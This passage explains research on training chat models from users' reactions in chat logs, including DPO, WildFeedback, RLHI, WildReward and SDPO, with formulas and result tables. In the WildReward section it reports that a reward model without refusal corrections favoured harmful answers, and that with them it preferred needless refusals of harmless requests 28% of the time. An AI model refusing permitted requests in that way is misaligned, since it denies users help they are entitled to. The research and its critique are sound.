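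loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the better response and y_l is the worse one, while π_θ and σ are the same as in KTO.

In the literature example, x is the conversation up to the user's question, y_w is the precise answer and y_l is the elementary one. Before training, π_θ and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers are 200 words long. If training makes each word of the precise answer 5% more probable and each word of the elementary one 5% less probable, the logarithms become about +10 and −10. Their difference times β is 2, and the loss falls to 0.13.

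The loss would be the same if the logarithms were −10 and −30, because it depends only on the gap between them. DPO can therefore reduce the loss by widening the gap while making both answers less likely. Shi and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the rewrites, which makes it more likely to write them before DPO begins.

DPO also weights each pair by σ(reward of the response labelled worse − reward of the one labelled better), where the rewards are implied by the model's own probabilities. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so training shifts towards pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model degenerate. In chat logs, however, a rewrite may be worse than the original. If the model correctly ranks the original higher, DPO treats that ranking as an error to correct, and the weight approaches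 1. KTO eventually ignores such examples, so DPO depends more on removing bad pairs before training.

### How WildFeedback makes its pairs

Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback's pairs in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a conversation that contains feedback, finds the user's first attempt at the request, and summarises the user's preferences in complete sentences.
2. The conversation up to the criticised response becomes the prompt, and the criticised response becomes the worse half of the pair.
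3. GPT-4 answers the prompt again, with the summarised preferences as its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). This answer becomes the better half.

Some users want answers that a developer wouldn't want a model to give, such as "unfiltered" ones. Shi and colleagues therefore add the instruction "The response should be safe" when generating the better response. OpenAI's moderation software also removed some conversations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions are not foolproof.

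The result is 20,281 pairs. The prompts average 929 tokens because they include the earlier conversation. Prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which GPT-4 rates the responses, average 159 tokens.

Shi and colleagues also made an on-policy version, in which the model being trained writes both responses. It writes the better one with GPT-4's summary of the user's preferences in its system prompt, and the worse one without the summary. These pairs keep the user's request but not the response that annoyed the user.

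GPT-4 checked the pairs against the users' preferences, and only about half of the small models' rewrites passed. Shi and colleagues discarded the rest, which left 9,194 pairs for Phi 3, 10,659 for LLaMA 3 and 11,509 for Qwen 2. GPT-4's own rewrites passed a little over 70% of the time, but the researchers kept all of them, including those that failed. In up to 30% of the GPT-4 pairs, the "better" response may therefore be no better by the user's standard.

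### WildFeedback against UltraFeedback

Shi and colleagues published the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, but the three models they trained date from 2024. The models could already chat before this training. They gave each model one round of SFT on the better responses and one round of DPO on the pairs.

The controls used requests from UltraFeedback and no user feedback. In the GPT-4 control, GPT-4 wrote two answers to each of 20,000 requests and chose the better one. In the on-policy control, the model being trained wrote five answers, GPT-4 chose the best, and one of the other four became the worse response.

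The table gives scores on three benchmarks, all judged by a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | None | 24.3 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 7.32 |
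| | WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0 | 27.1 | 30.1 | 7.42 |
| | UltraFeedback, on-policy | 27.2 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 7.40 |
| | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 32.4 | 7.75 |
| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 32.5 | 38.4 | 30.5 | 7.68 |
| LLaMA 3 | None | 22.9 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 7.10 |
| | WildFeedback, on-policy | 30.1 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 7.15 |
| | UltraFeedback, on-policy | 28.8 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 7.04 |
| | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 7.57 |
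| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 32.2 | 43.2 | 32.6 | 7.49 |
| Qwen 2 | None | 28.7 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 7.55 |
| | WildFeedback, on-policy | 42.6 | 34.4 | 36.1 | 8.02 |
| | UltraFeedback, on-policy | 38.3 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 7.72 |
| | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 27.9 | 7.60 |
| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 7.66 |

Training on WildFeedback improved every model on every benchmark. UltraFeedback did better in 5 of the 24 comparisons between the two datasets, though Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently beat it. Three of the five were on AlpacaEval's raw win rate, including the largest, a 4.5-point margin when LLaMA 3 was trained on its own responses. The other two were on length-controlled AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, when Qwen 2 was trained on GPT-4's responses.

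Most of WildFeedback's leads over UltraFeedback are small. Averaged over the six versions, WildFeedback added 9.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 10.0 on Arena-Hard, while UltraFeedback added 8.0 and 7.8. Training on UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback, therefore achieved about four fifths of WildFeedback's gain. The remaining gain of roughly two points may not all come from user feedback, because WildFeedback's requests were also longer and came from real conversations.

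### Users' complaints or a better writer

In the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback, some of the improvement may also come from using a stronger model for the rewrites. GPT-3.5 Turbo and older versions of GPT-4 wrote the criticised responses, and GPT-4o wrote the rewrites. On WildBench, GPT-4o scores 59.3 and a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0. In many pairs, GPT-4o's answer would probably have been better even without the complaint.

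The on-policy results show that a model can improve without learning from GPT-4's rewrites. Qwen 2 did better on all four measures when it learned from its own rewrites, though Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 did better with GPT-4's. GPT-4 still summarised the preferences and filtered the pairs in the on-policy version.

A more direct test would be to train on from-scratch rewrites, in which GPT-4 answers the same requests without seeing the users' preferences. If this worked equally well, what the users wrote would have helped only by marking which responses to replace. Shi and colleagues did not run this control. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps and found mixed results.

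Preference pairs can be useful even without human judgments of the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote one response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the other. The developers assumed that the larger model's response was better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) adds that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when the better one is weak. WildFeedback's pairs could work the same way, with the complaints serving mainly to select responses by older models.

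Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *DRIFT*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs built from WildFeedback's complaints, using the criticised response as the worse one and a new response from the model in training as the better one. In the main version, they gave the model the complaint and an instruction to improve. In another, they gave it only the original request, so it wrote its response from scratch.

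| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7 |
| From-scratch rewrites, one round | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Guided rewrites, one round | 50.6 | 43.9 |
| From-scratch rewrites, two rounds | 51.0 | 45.5 |
| Guided rewrites, two rounds | 51.7 | 46.6 |

Rewrites made from scratch scored higher after one round and those guided by the complaint scored higher after two, so seeing the complaint made little difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to using real criticised responses as the worse one in each pair. But when they tested responses that GPT-4 had rated poorly in UltraFeedback instead, these worked about as well on WildBench. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.3 with the UltraFeedback responses and 51.7 with WildFeedback, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.3 and 58.3 respectively.

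Some of the improvement also came from a warm-up on 491 pairs that needed no rewriting. In these conversations, the user complained, the chatbot tried again, and the user was satisfied, so the log already contained both the rejected and the preferred response. Training on these pairs alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 37.7 to 42.7, though its WildBench score hardly changed.

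Wang and colleagues also tested pairs similar to Shi's on-policy version, in which the model in training wrote both responses and the complaint guided only the better one. On WildBench, the model did worse than before training in six of eight results, across two model sizes, two amounts of data and two rounds. The same idea may have worked for Shi and colleagues because of their filter, since Wang and colleagues kept pairs in which the model had failed to follow the user's wishes.

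### Meta's personalised version

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared guided rewrites with from-scratch rewrites in their work on Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They took WildChat messages in which users retried a request with feedback, and had a model revise the previous response using the user's message itself rather than a summary. They instructed the model to keep the revision to a similar length unless the user wanted more, to follow safety guidelines whatever the user suggested, and not to mention the feedback.

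They also gave each user a persona, a list of up to five points describing how the user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes the persona after reading the user's messages, and the persona becomes part of the system prompt. Training uses the DPO loss, except that every probability π(y|x) becomes π(y|x, p), where p is the persona.

Including a persona in the preference pair makes personal complaints, such as the request for a vegan pasta recipe, safer to train on. A pair with the persona "prefers vegan food" can teach the model to suggest vegan recipes to people with that preference.

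Jin and colleagues chose English-speaking users with between 3 and 100 conversations and had a language model select those who gave meaningful feedback. The guided rewrites came from the conversations of 1,268 users.

They did not want to train on text from OpenAI's models, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct regenerate every assistant turn. They also used this model to write the rewrites, and it was the model they trained. This avoids off-policy data, but the users had complained about ChatGPT's responses and never saw Llama's. For example, Llama's replacement for the essay that prompted "i said 2000 + word" could already have been long enough, and the rewrite would then correct a fault that the replacement didn't have.

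Filtering removed some of these mistakes. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored both responses given the persona, and Jin and colleagues dropped any rewrite that scored below the original. They also kept a pair only if the original was fairly long and scored at least −1, and the two scores differed by no more than 1. They reasoned that short responses and large score differences often come from unclear requests. These rules may also have removed some of the clearest failures.

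### Guided and from-scratch rewrites compared

Jin and colleagues tested the models on the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. At every turn, OpenAI's o3 model compared the new response with ChatGPT's original one. It judged which suited the user's persona better, which followed the instructions better, and which the user would prefer overall. The table shows how often the trained model won. In the from-scratch control, Llama answered each request again without seeing its earlier response or the feedback.

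| Training | Persona in the test prompt | Personalisation | Instruction-following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| None | Yes | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| From-scratch rewrites | No | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| From-scratch rewrites | Yes | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| Guided rewrites | No | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Guided rewrites | Yes | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

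From-scratch rewrites account for about 70% of the overall gain, with or without a persona. Guided rewrites add 6 to 8 points, which is better evidence for the value of users' words than WildFeedback provides. Without a persona, this extra gain is 9.8 points on opening requests and 4.0 on follow-up messages, which fits the method's aim of teaching the model to answer well before anyone complains.

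The advantage in personalisation is 2.1 points without a persona and 7.9 with one. The larger figure may be inflated because the judge also writes a persona, using the same prompt and conversation history as the model under test. A model trained to satisfy such personas has an advantage with this judge, whether or not the real user would agree with the judge's scores.

On standard benchmarks, which have no personas, the feedback made less difference:

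| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| From-scratch rewrites | 34.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| Guided rewrites | 35.2 | 38.5 | 51.2 |

Guided rewrites lead by 7.5 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate but by only 0.5 after correcting for length. The model trained on them probably wrote longer answers, despite the instruction to limit the length of the rewrites.

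The reward model probably explains why from-scratch rewrites helped so much. A second answer from the same model should on average be no better than the first, but the reward model kept only the second answers that it scored at least as highly. A test by Jin and colleagues supports this. Without filtering, guided rewrites added only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with filtering, so the model improved little from complaints when no reward model checked the rewrites. The figures with filtering don't quite match the tables above, which imply gains of about 22 points on each, but the difference is very large either way.

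In Jin and colleagues' experiments, DPO, which also uses the worse responses, beat SFT on the same rewrites. Training on data from 1,268 users also beat training on an equal amount from 10 users, so data from a few heavy users is a poor substitute for data from a varied group.

In a human study, ten participants each judged 50 turns and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. This confirms that the trained model was better, but not that users' feedback made it better, because the study did not include the from-scratch model. Another limitation is that the participants were judging answers to other people's requests.

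### Gains that did not come from real complaints

A second RLHI method needs no feedback message. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the user's persona picks the best and worst as a preference pair. This method produced RLHI's highest AlpacaEval score, a length-controlled win rate of 77.9%. The score was 77.0% when the reward model chose without the persona, so the persona contributed very little to the result.

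RLHI's gains in reasoning came from simulated users. Jin and colleagues could find no public log of real people discussing hard reasoning problems, so they took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user then pointed to the first wrong step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Llama revised the solution, and the two versions formed a pair. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%:

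| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | Maths | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Maths | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Many fields | 44.9% | 50.1% |

Few real users could find the first wrong step in a difficult proof every time, although Jin and colleagues describe this feedback as realistic because it doesn't include the correct answer. The simulated users could do so only because paid annotators had already found those steps, and naturally occurring feedback is meant to avoid that expense. The experiment also had no from-scratch control, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on maths problems.

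### What users leave out of their complaints

A guided rewrite can only address what the user wrote, and users often leave out some of what they think about a response. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, asked 1,058 people to use chatbots for their own tasks and to note privately why they sent each message and how they felt about each response. One participant, an inexperienced traveller preparing for a conference abroad, found the model's checklist generic and thought it overlooked the conference. The participant's follow-up message mentioned neither problem and only asked for a structured breakdown. A rewrite based on that message would probably have been a better-organised version of the same generic list.

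*ThoughtTrace* reports that training on responses a model had rewritten using these private thoughts raised the win rate by 25.6%. Public chat logs don't include such thoughts, and frontier models often failed to infer them from the conversation. Only 2.9% of user messages in *ThoughtTrace* retried or revised an earlier task, while 57% extended or built on one. The participants were paid volunteers, many of them using much newer models than WildChat's, so the 2.9% figure may not apply to ordinary use. If it does, newer logs will contain fewer plain complaints to base rewrites on.

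## Training a reward model on users' reactions

Each preference pair in WildFeedback covers a single request from WildChat, but a reward model trained on users' reactions can also score new responses to new requests. A developer can then have the current model write several answers to any prompt, score them, and train the model on the best and worst. Training the model on its own answers avoids much of the problem with off-policy data, although the scores still depend on how people reacted to older models.

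Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers to predict, for example, whether a user's next message would be long or joyful, and used them to pick the best of 20 candidate replies for Meta's BlenderBot chatbot. Han and colleagues used their predictor of heart reactions as one of three rewards. A classifier's probabilities can rank responses, and both groups used them that way, so Peng and colleagues go too far when they argue that such yes/no classifiers can't rank responses and so can't serve as reward models. But a yes/no label doesn't distinguish a small correction from an outright rejection.

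A reward model has a harder task than the detectors that label feedback, because it has to predict the user's reaction without seeing it. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) measured the difference on an earlier set of chatbot conversations. A classifier given only the conversation and the response reached a balanced accuracy of about 75% in predicting whether the user was satisfied, where guessing gives 50%. When it was also given the user's next message, it reached about 95%.

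### How WildReward gets its labels

Peng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, built a reward model called WildReward from WildChat-4.8M and published it at ACL in July 2026. They prepared the data in four steps:

1. gpt-oss-120b placed each follow-up message on the five-level satisfaction scale, with neutral as the default.
2. A program looked for implicit praise among the neutral messages. It converted messages into embeddings and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A neutral message became positive if its similarity to a positive message within two turns was above 0.6. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%.
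3. gpt-oss-120b reread the request and response behind each complaint, and judged whether the model had refused and whether the request was harmful. The researchers corrected the labels of about 572 complaints about justified refusals.
4. They dropped the messages that were still neutral, which had been the great majority. About 186,000 responses remained, each with the preceding conversation and one of four labels.

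The second step assumes that a user who is pleased with one answer was probably also pleased with a nearby answer on the same topic. Peng and colleagues checked 20 examples, and 90% supported this assumption. With so small a sample, the true share could be between about 68% and 99%.

In the third step, the researchers replace the labels based on users' reactions in 572 examples. They don't say which level they assigned instead, but the new labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgments about what a model should refuse.

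Dropping the neutral messages avoids counting them as signs of dislike. As *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a user who doesn't react to a response didn't necessarily dislike it. The paper also warns that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction, which dropping the neutral messages doesn't fix. Code that fails to run is easier to notice than a wrong date in a history essay, so a dataset of reactions could contain many complaints about code and few about history, even if the answers were equally bad.

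### Scoring with ordinal regression

The four remaining levels have an order: explicit rejection is 1, error correction 2, positive engagement 3 and explicit satisfaction 4. WildReward reads the conversation, the request and the response, together called x, and estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Peng and colleagues train it with ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered categories, which minimises this loss:

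loss = −Σ [I(y > k) log P(y > k | x) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k | x))], summed over k = 1, 2 and 3

I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 if it isn't, so each term rewards a correct answer to one yes/no question. The final score adds up the probabilities:

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. This is also the average label under the model's predictions, because the probabilities imply a 10% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 40% of level 3 and 20% of level 4.

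If the user's reaction was positive engagement, the loss for this example is −(log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.8), or 0.84. The loss is 1.24 if the user corrected an error and 3.44 if the user rejected the response, so it increases with the size of the misjudgement.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs two answers to the same request and uses only the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one request would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, so training does not make scores comparable between requests. Ordinal regression can learn from one answer at a time and puts all answers on the same scale, so in principle a score of 2.7 means the same for a poem as for a spreadsheet formula.

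Peng and colleagues add that ordinal regression doesn't assume equal gaps between the levels. That is true of the loss, but the score gives the step from rejection to correction the same weight as the step from engagement to satisfaction. The lowest levels may also depend more on how the user phrases feedback than on the response. In the labelling instructions, "This is wrong." is a rejection and "You calculated the last step wrong." is a correction, but two users could write these about the same answer.

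### Comparison with reward models trained on pairs

Peng and colleagues trained two versions of WildReward, from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight existing reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks mostly ask a reward model to choose the better of two responses:

- RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench varies the style of the responses. In its hard version, the wrong answer has the more attractive style.
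- PPE has one part based on people's real preferences and another that tests whether a reward model can pick correct answers from a larger set.
- JudgeBench contains difficult problems in areas such as maths and coding.

The eight competing models don't include the strongest open reward models of the time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had trained a series of these models on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected using human checks and language models. One model in the series also started from Qwen3-8B, so the table includes it for comparison.

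| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Range of the eight rivals | WildReward-8B's rank among the nine | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8–95.1 | 8th | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5–92.2 | 6th | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5–80.0 | 2nd | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1–62.8 | 1st | 70.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 59.2–64.6 | 5th | 70.6 |
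| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6–64.4 | 1st | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7–70.2 | 4th | 73.4 |

WildReward scored higher than the eight other models it was compared with on the hard version of RM-Bench and on PPE's correctness test. On RewardBench, it beat only Athene-RM-8B. The weaker RewardBench result may not matter much, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 doesn't reliably improve results elsewhere.

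Peng and colleagues write that WildReward surpasses much larger reward models with 70 billion parameters. WildReward scored highest on two of the seven tests, but INF-ORM, one of the two 70-billion-parameter models, beat it on the other five.

WildReward's most impressive result is on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. Three of the eight other reward models scored below 50% there, which is worse than guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward makes fewer of these errors because users complain about answers that are long but wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward's base model could also explain part of its lead, since the other reward models were built on older models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The Skywork model trained from Qwen3-8B scored almost the same as WildReward on this test without relying on users' follow-up messages.

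Skywork-Reward-V2 was better on every measure, by 7 points or more on all but one. At 4 billion parameters, however, WildReward was slightly ahead on hard RM-Bench, with 68.6 to Skywork's 67.9. Skywork had about 140 times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that training on pairs works better than training on reactions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that careful selection can make up for a small dataset. About 290,000 of their pairs were enough for an early 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. But the smaller model started from Llama 3.1, and of their finished 8-billion-parameter models, the one built on Llama did better than the one built on Qwen.

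WildReward did best on correctness and only middling on human preference, which is odd given that it learned from people's reactions. This may be because some of its labels come from gpt-oss-120b's own opinion of the response, which the labelling instructions allow when a user's follow-up message is unclear. A useful control would be to train the same Qwen3 model on ratings that gpt-oss-120b gives without seeing the follow-up messages. Peng and colleagues didn't run this, so it's uncertain how much of WildReward's ability comes from users' reactions.

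### What 572 corrected labels changed

To test their data preparation, Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without the recovered praise, without the refusal corrections, and without either. The table gives accuracy on the normal version of RM-Bench. Its safety questions involve either a sensitive request, where the refusal is the better response, or a harmless one, where the helpful answer is better.

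| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without recovered praise | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without refusal corrections | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without the 572 corrections, which make up 0.3% of the dataset, accuracy on requests that a model should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The reward model had learned from annoyed users to score refusals low, and it gave the harmful answer the higher score about seven times in ten. A chat model trained on those scores would learn to comply with such requests.

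But the corrections also lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, which Peng and colleagues don't discuss. The corrected reward model therefore scores a needless refusal above a helpful answer in 28% of these cases, compared with 3% before. Average accuracy over the two kinds of question still rose from about 63% to 81%, so the corrections did more than make the model favour refusals in general. However, a developer who used this reward model would risk training a chatbot that refuses too much.

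The safety scores seem generally fragile. Removing the recovered praise, which has no obvious connection with refusals, lowered the "should refuse" score by 22 points. But without the refusal corrections, removing the praise raised that score by 11 points. Outside safety, no change exceeded 2.3 points, so the evidence that either step improves ordinary scoring is weak.

Han and colleagues had the same problem with refusals, but filtering their data barely helped, perhaps because of how they labeled it. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, so nearly all refusals were negative, whether or not the user objected. In Peng's dataset, a refusal is negative only if the user complained about it, so far fewer labels need fixing.

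### More users for the same amount of data

Peng and colleagues also tested whether it matters how many people the feedback comes from. They built two series of training sets with matching sizes, one with ten times as many users as the other, and trained a reward model on each set. Larger training sets generally gave better results on RM-Bench, and at every size the model trained on feedback from more users did better.

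This fits Jin's result that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from 10 users. Peng and colleagues think a more diverse group gives more robust feedback because any one person's habits have less influence. More varied subject matter could also explain the result. Someone who returns to WildChat 50 times to continue the same story contributes 50 similar examples, while 50 people are likely to ask about many different things. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but either way a developer should limit how much data each user contributes.

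### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 80% sure which of two responses is better, it should be correct about 80% of the time. WildReward doesn't state a confidence for pairs, so Peng and colleagues derived one from the difference between the two scores:

confidence = σ(a × difference + b)

They chose a and b to fit half of the normal RM-Bench questions and tested the result on the other half. On average, confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, one of the eight rivals. Because a and b were fitted to the same benchmark, the low error doesn't mean that confidence would be as accurate on other kinds of questions.

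The score differences still help in deciding which judgements to trust. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, accuracy rose to 87%, and about half of the pairs remained. If these figures are for the larger WildReward, its accuracy on the other half was only about 70%. A developer could have a stronger model or a person judge those pairs.

### Predicting how users react

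Comparable scores matter most when the responses answer different requests. For example, a developer might want to block any response that scores below 2. Peng and colleagues tested whether scores were comparable across requests, using 948 WildChat responses held out of training, some followed by positive feedback and others by negative. They measured how often a randomly chosen response with positive feedback scored higher than a randomly chosen one with negative feedback (ROC-AUC). WildReward did much better than the conventional reward models.

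The test favours WildReward, however, because its labels come from the same pipeline as the training data. If gpt-oss-120b tends to mistake a certain kind of message for praise, WildReward will have learned the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct. Two of the researchers removed complaints that were matters of taste, but they describe no similar check of the positive examples.

The conventional models had not been trained on these labels or to compare answers to different requests. WildReward could also score higher by recognising the kinds of request that tend to draw praise, such as requests for stories, but this would not help it choose between two versions of the same story. A test on reactions labelled by people, with positive and negative examples matched by type of request, would be more convincing.

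### Using the scores to train a chat model

Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on about 20,000 prompts. The prompts came from Infinity-Instruct, a separate dataset, so no WildChat user had reacted to the answers. About 60% of the prompts were subjective tasks, and the rest were maths and commonsense reasoning.

Two runs trained Llama with DPO, using WildReward's scores to choose preference pairs. In the offline run, Llama wrote four answers to each prompt before training began, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. In the online run, Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt during training, so the pairs came from the current version of the model. A third run used online DPO with ArmoRM's scores instead of WildReward's.

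| Training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 78.7 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward | 84.3 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 80.9 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 86.7 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 80.6 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 87.9 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 82.1 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

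Online training with WildReward raised the average by 4.5 points, about twice the gain from ArmoRM, which learned from conventional preference data. WildReward did better than ArmoRM on five of the six benchmarks and worse on MMLU-Pro. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on a chat log can improve a model that has already had extensive preference training. It's weaker evidence that users' reactions are better than annotators' choices, because ArmoRM started from an older base model. Skywork-Reward-V2 would have been a stronger baseline.

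WildReward's largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that it captures authentic human preferences. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers on both benchmarks, and no people compared the trained models' answers.

Offline training raised the average by only 0.5 points. Peng and colleagues suspect that the fixed answers became less relevant as the model changed, and they recommend online training for testing reward models. But some of the online version's advantage could come from choosing among eight answers instead of four, which usually gives a clearer difference between the best and the worst.

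The experiment was too limited to rule out a side effect like the one Han and colleagues found, where a model trained to get heart reactions began saying goodbye too often. None of the six benchmarks is likely to detect such a habit, and Peng and colleagues didn't test the trained model with live users.

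## Learning directly from the user's next message, without labels

WildReward needed one language model to label users' reactions and another to learn from the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither. A chat model can often correct an answer when given the user's complaint, so they train it to give the better answer without the complaint.

The method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation usually means training a model to imitate a stronger one. In SDPO, the stronger model is the same model with the user's next message added to its prompt.

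### A score for every word

SDPO turns a conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including the user's latest request, y is the model's response, and o is the user's next message. A conversation with four responses, each followed by a user message, gives four triples with overlapping histories.

The model doesn't write a new response. It computes how probable the original response is under two prompts. The first contains only x. The second adds a note that presents o as a future user message, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". Each token of the response (a word or part of a word) then gets a score, called its advantage:

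A_i = log π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the response before it, and π_θ is again the model in training. In the water example, the user replied to "YES, water is wet" with "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the probability of a comma after "YES", which would start a longer sentence, is 0.4 without this complaint in the prompt and 0.1 with it. The comma's advantage is then log(0.1 / 0.4), or about −1.39, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its advantage is about +0.41, so training makes it more likely. KTO would have treated the whole response as bad, including the correct first word.

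The same comparison can cover every token the model might have written at each position. The loss is then

loss = Σ_i KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i))

KL measures how far the model's predictions without the complaint are from its predictions with it. The bar means that each update treats the predictions with the complaint as fixed and changes only those without it. Suppose the only options after "YES" are a comma and stopping, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 without the complaint, and 0.1 and 0.9 with it. This position would then add 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9), or about 0.31, to the loss. That contribution reaches zero when the model is as likely to stop after "YES" without the complaint as with it.

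The online version of the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the developer records the probability of each token.
2. The user replies. If the conversation ends instead, there is no update.
3. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its answer, with the reply in the prompt.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

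Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the tokens that appear in the response, which is simpler than comparing every possible token. They prove that this gives the same update on average, as long as the model being trained generated the response itself.

### The link to a hidden reward

Alignment researchers often assume that a user has a hidden reward r(x, y), the value the user places on a response. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that SDPO implicitly maximises it. Their proposition is

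log(π_θ(y | x, o) / π_θ(y | x)) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The left side is the sum of the advantages over the whole response. The equation holds only on average over the messages a user might send, and it needs these assumptions:

- The user chooses a message with probability p(o | x, y) proportional to p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)). The first factor is how likely the message was before the user saw the response, and r(x, y, o) is the reward when that message follows.
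- The hidden reward r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages the user might send.
- With the message in its prompt, the model updates its beliefs about the response by Bayes' rule, so that π_θ(y | x, o) is proportional to π_θ(y | x) × p(o | x, y).

The researchers call this model of users highly stylised. One of its more specific problems is that Z depends on the response. The similar term in DPO depends only on the request, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Suppose a user values every possible continuation at 5 after answer A and at 1 after answer B. Answer A is clearly better, but log Z is also 5 for A and 1 for B, so the right side is zero for both.

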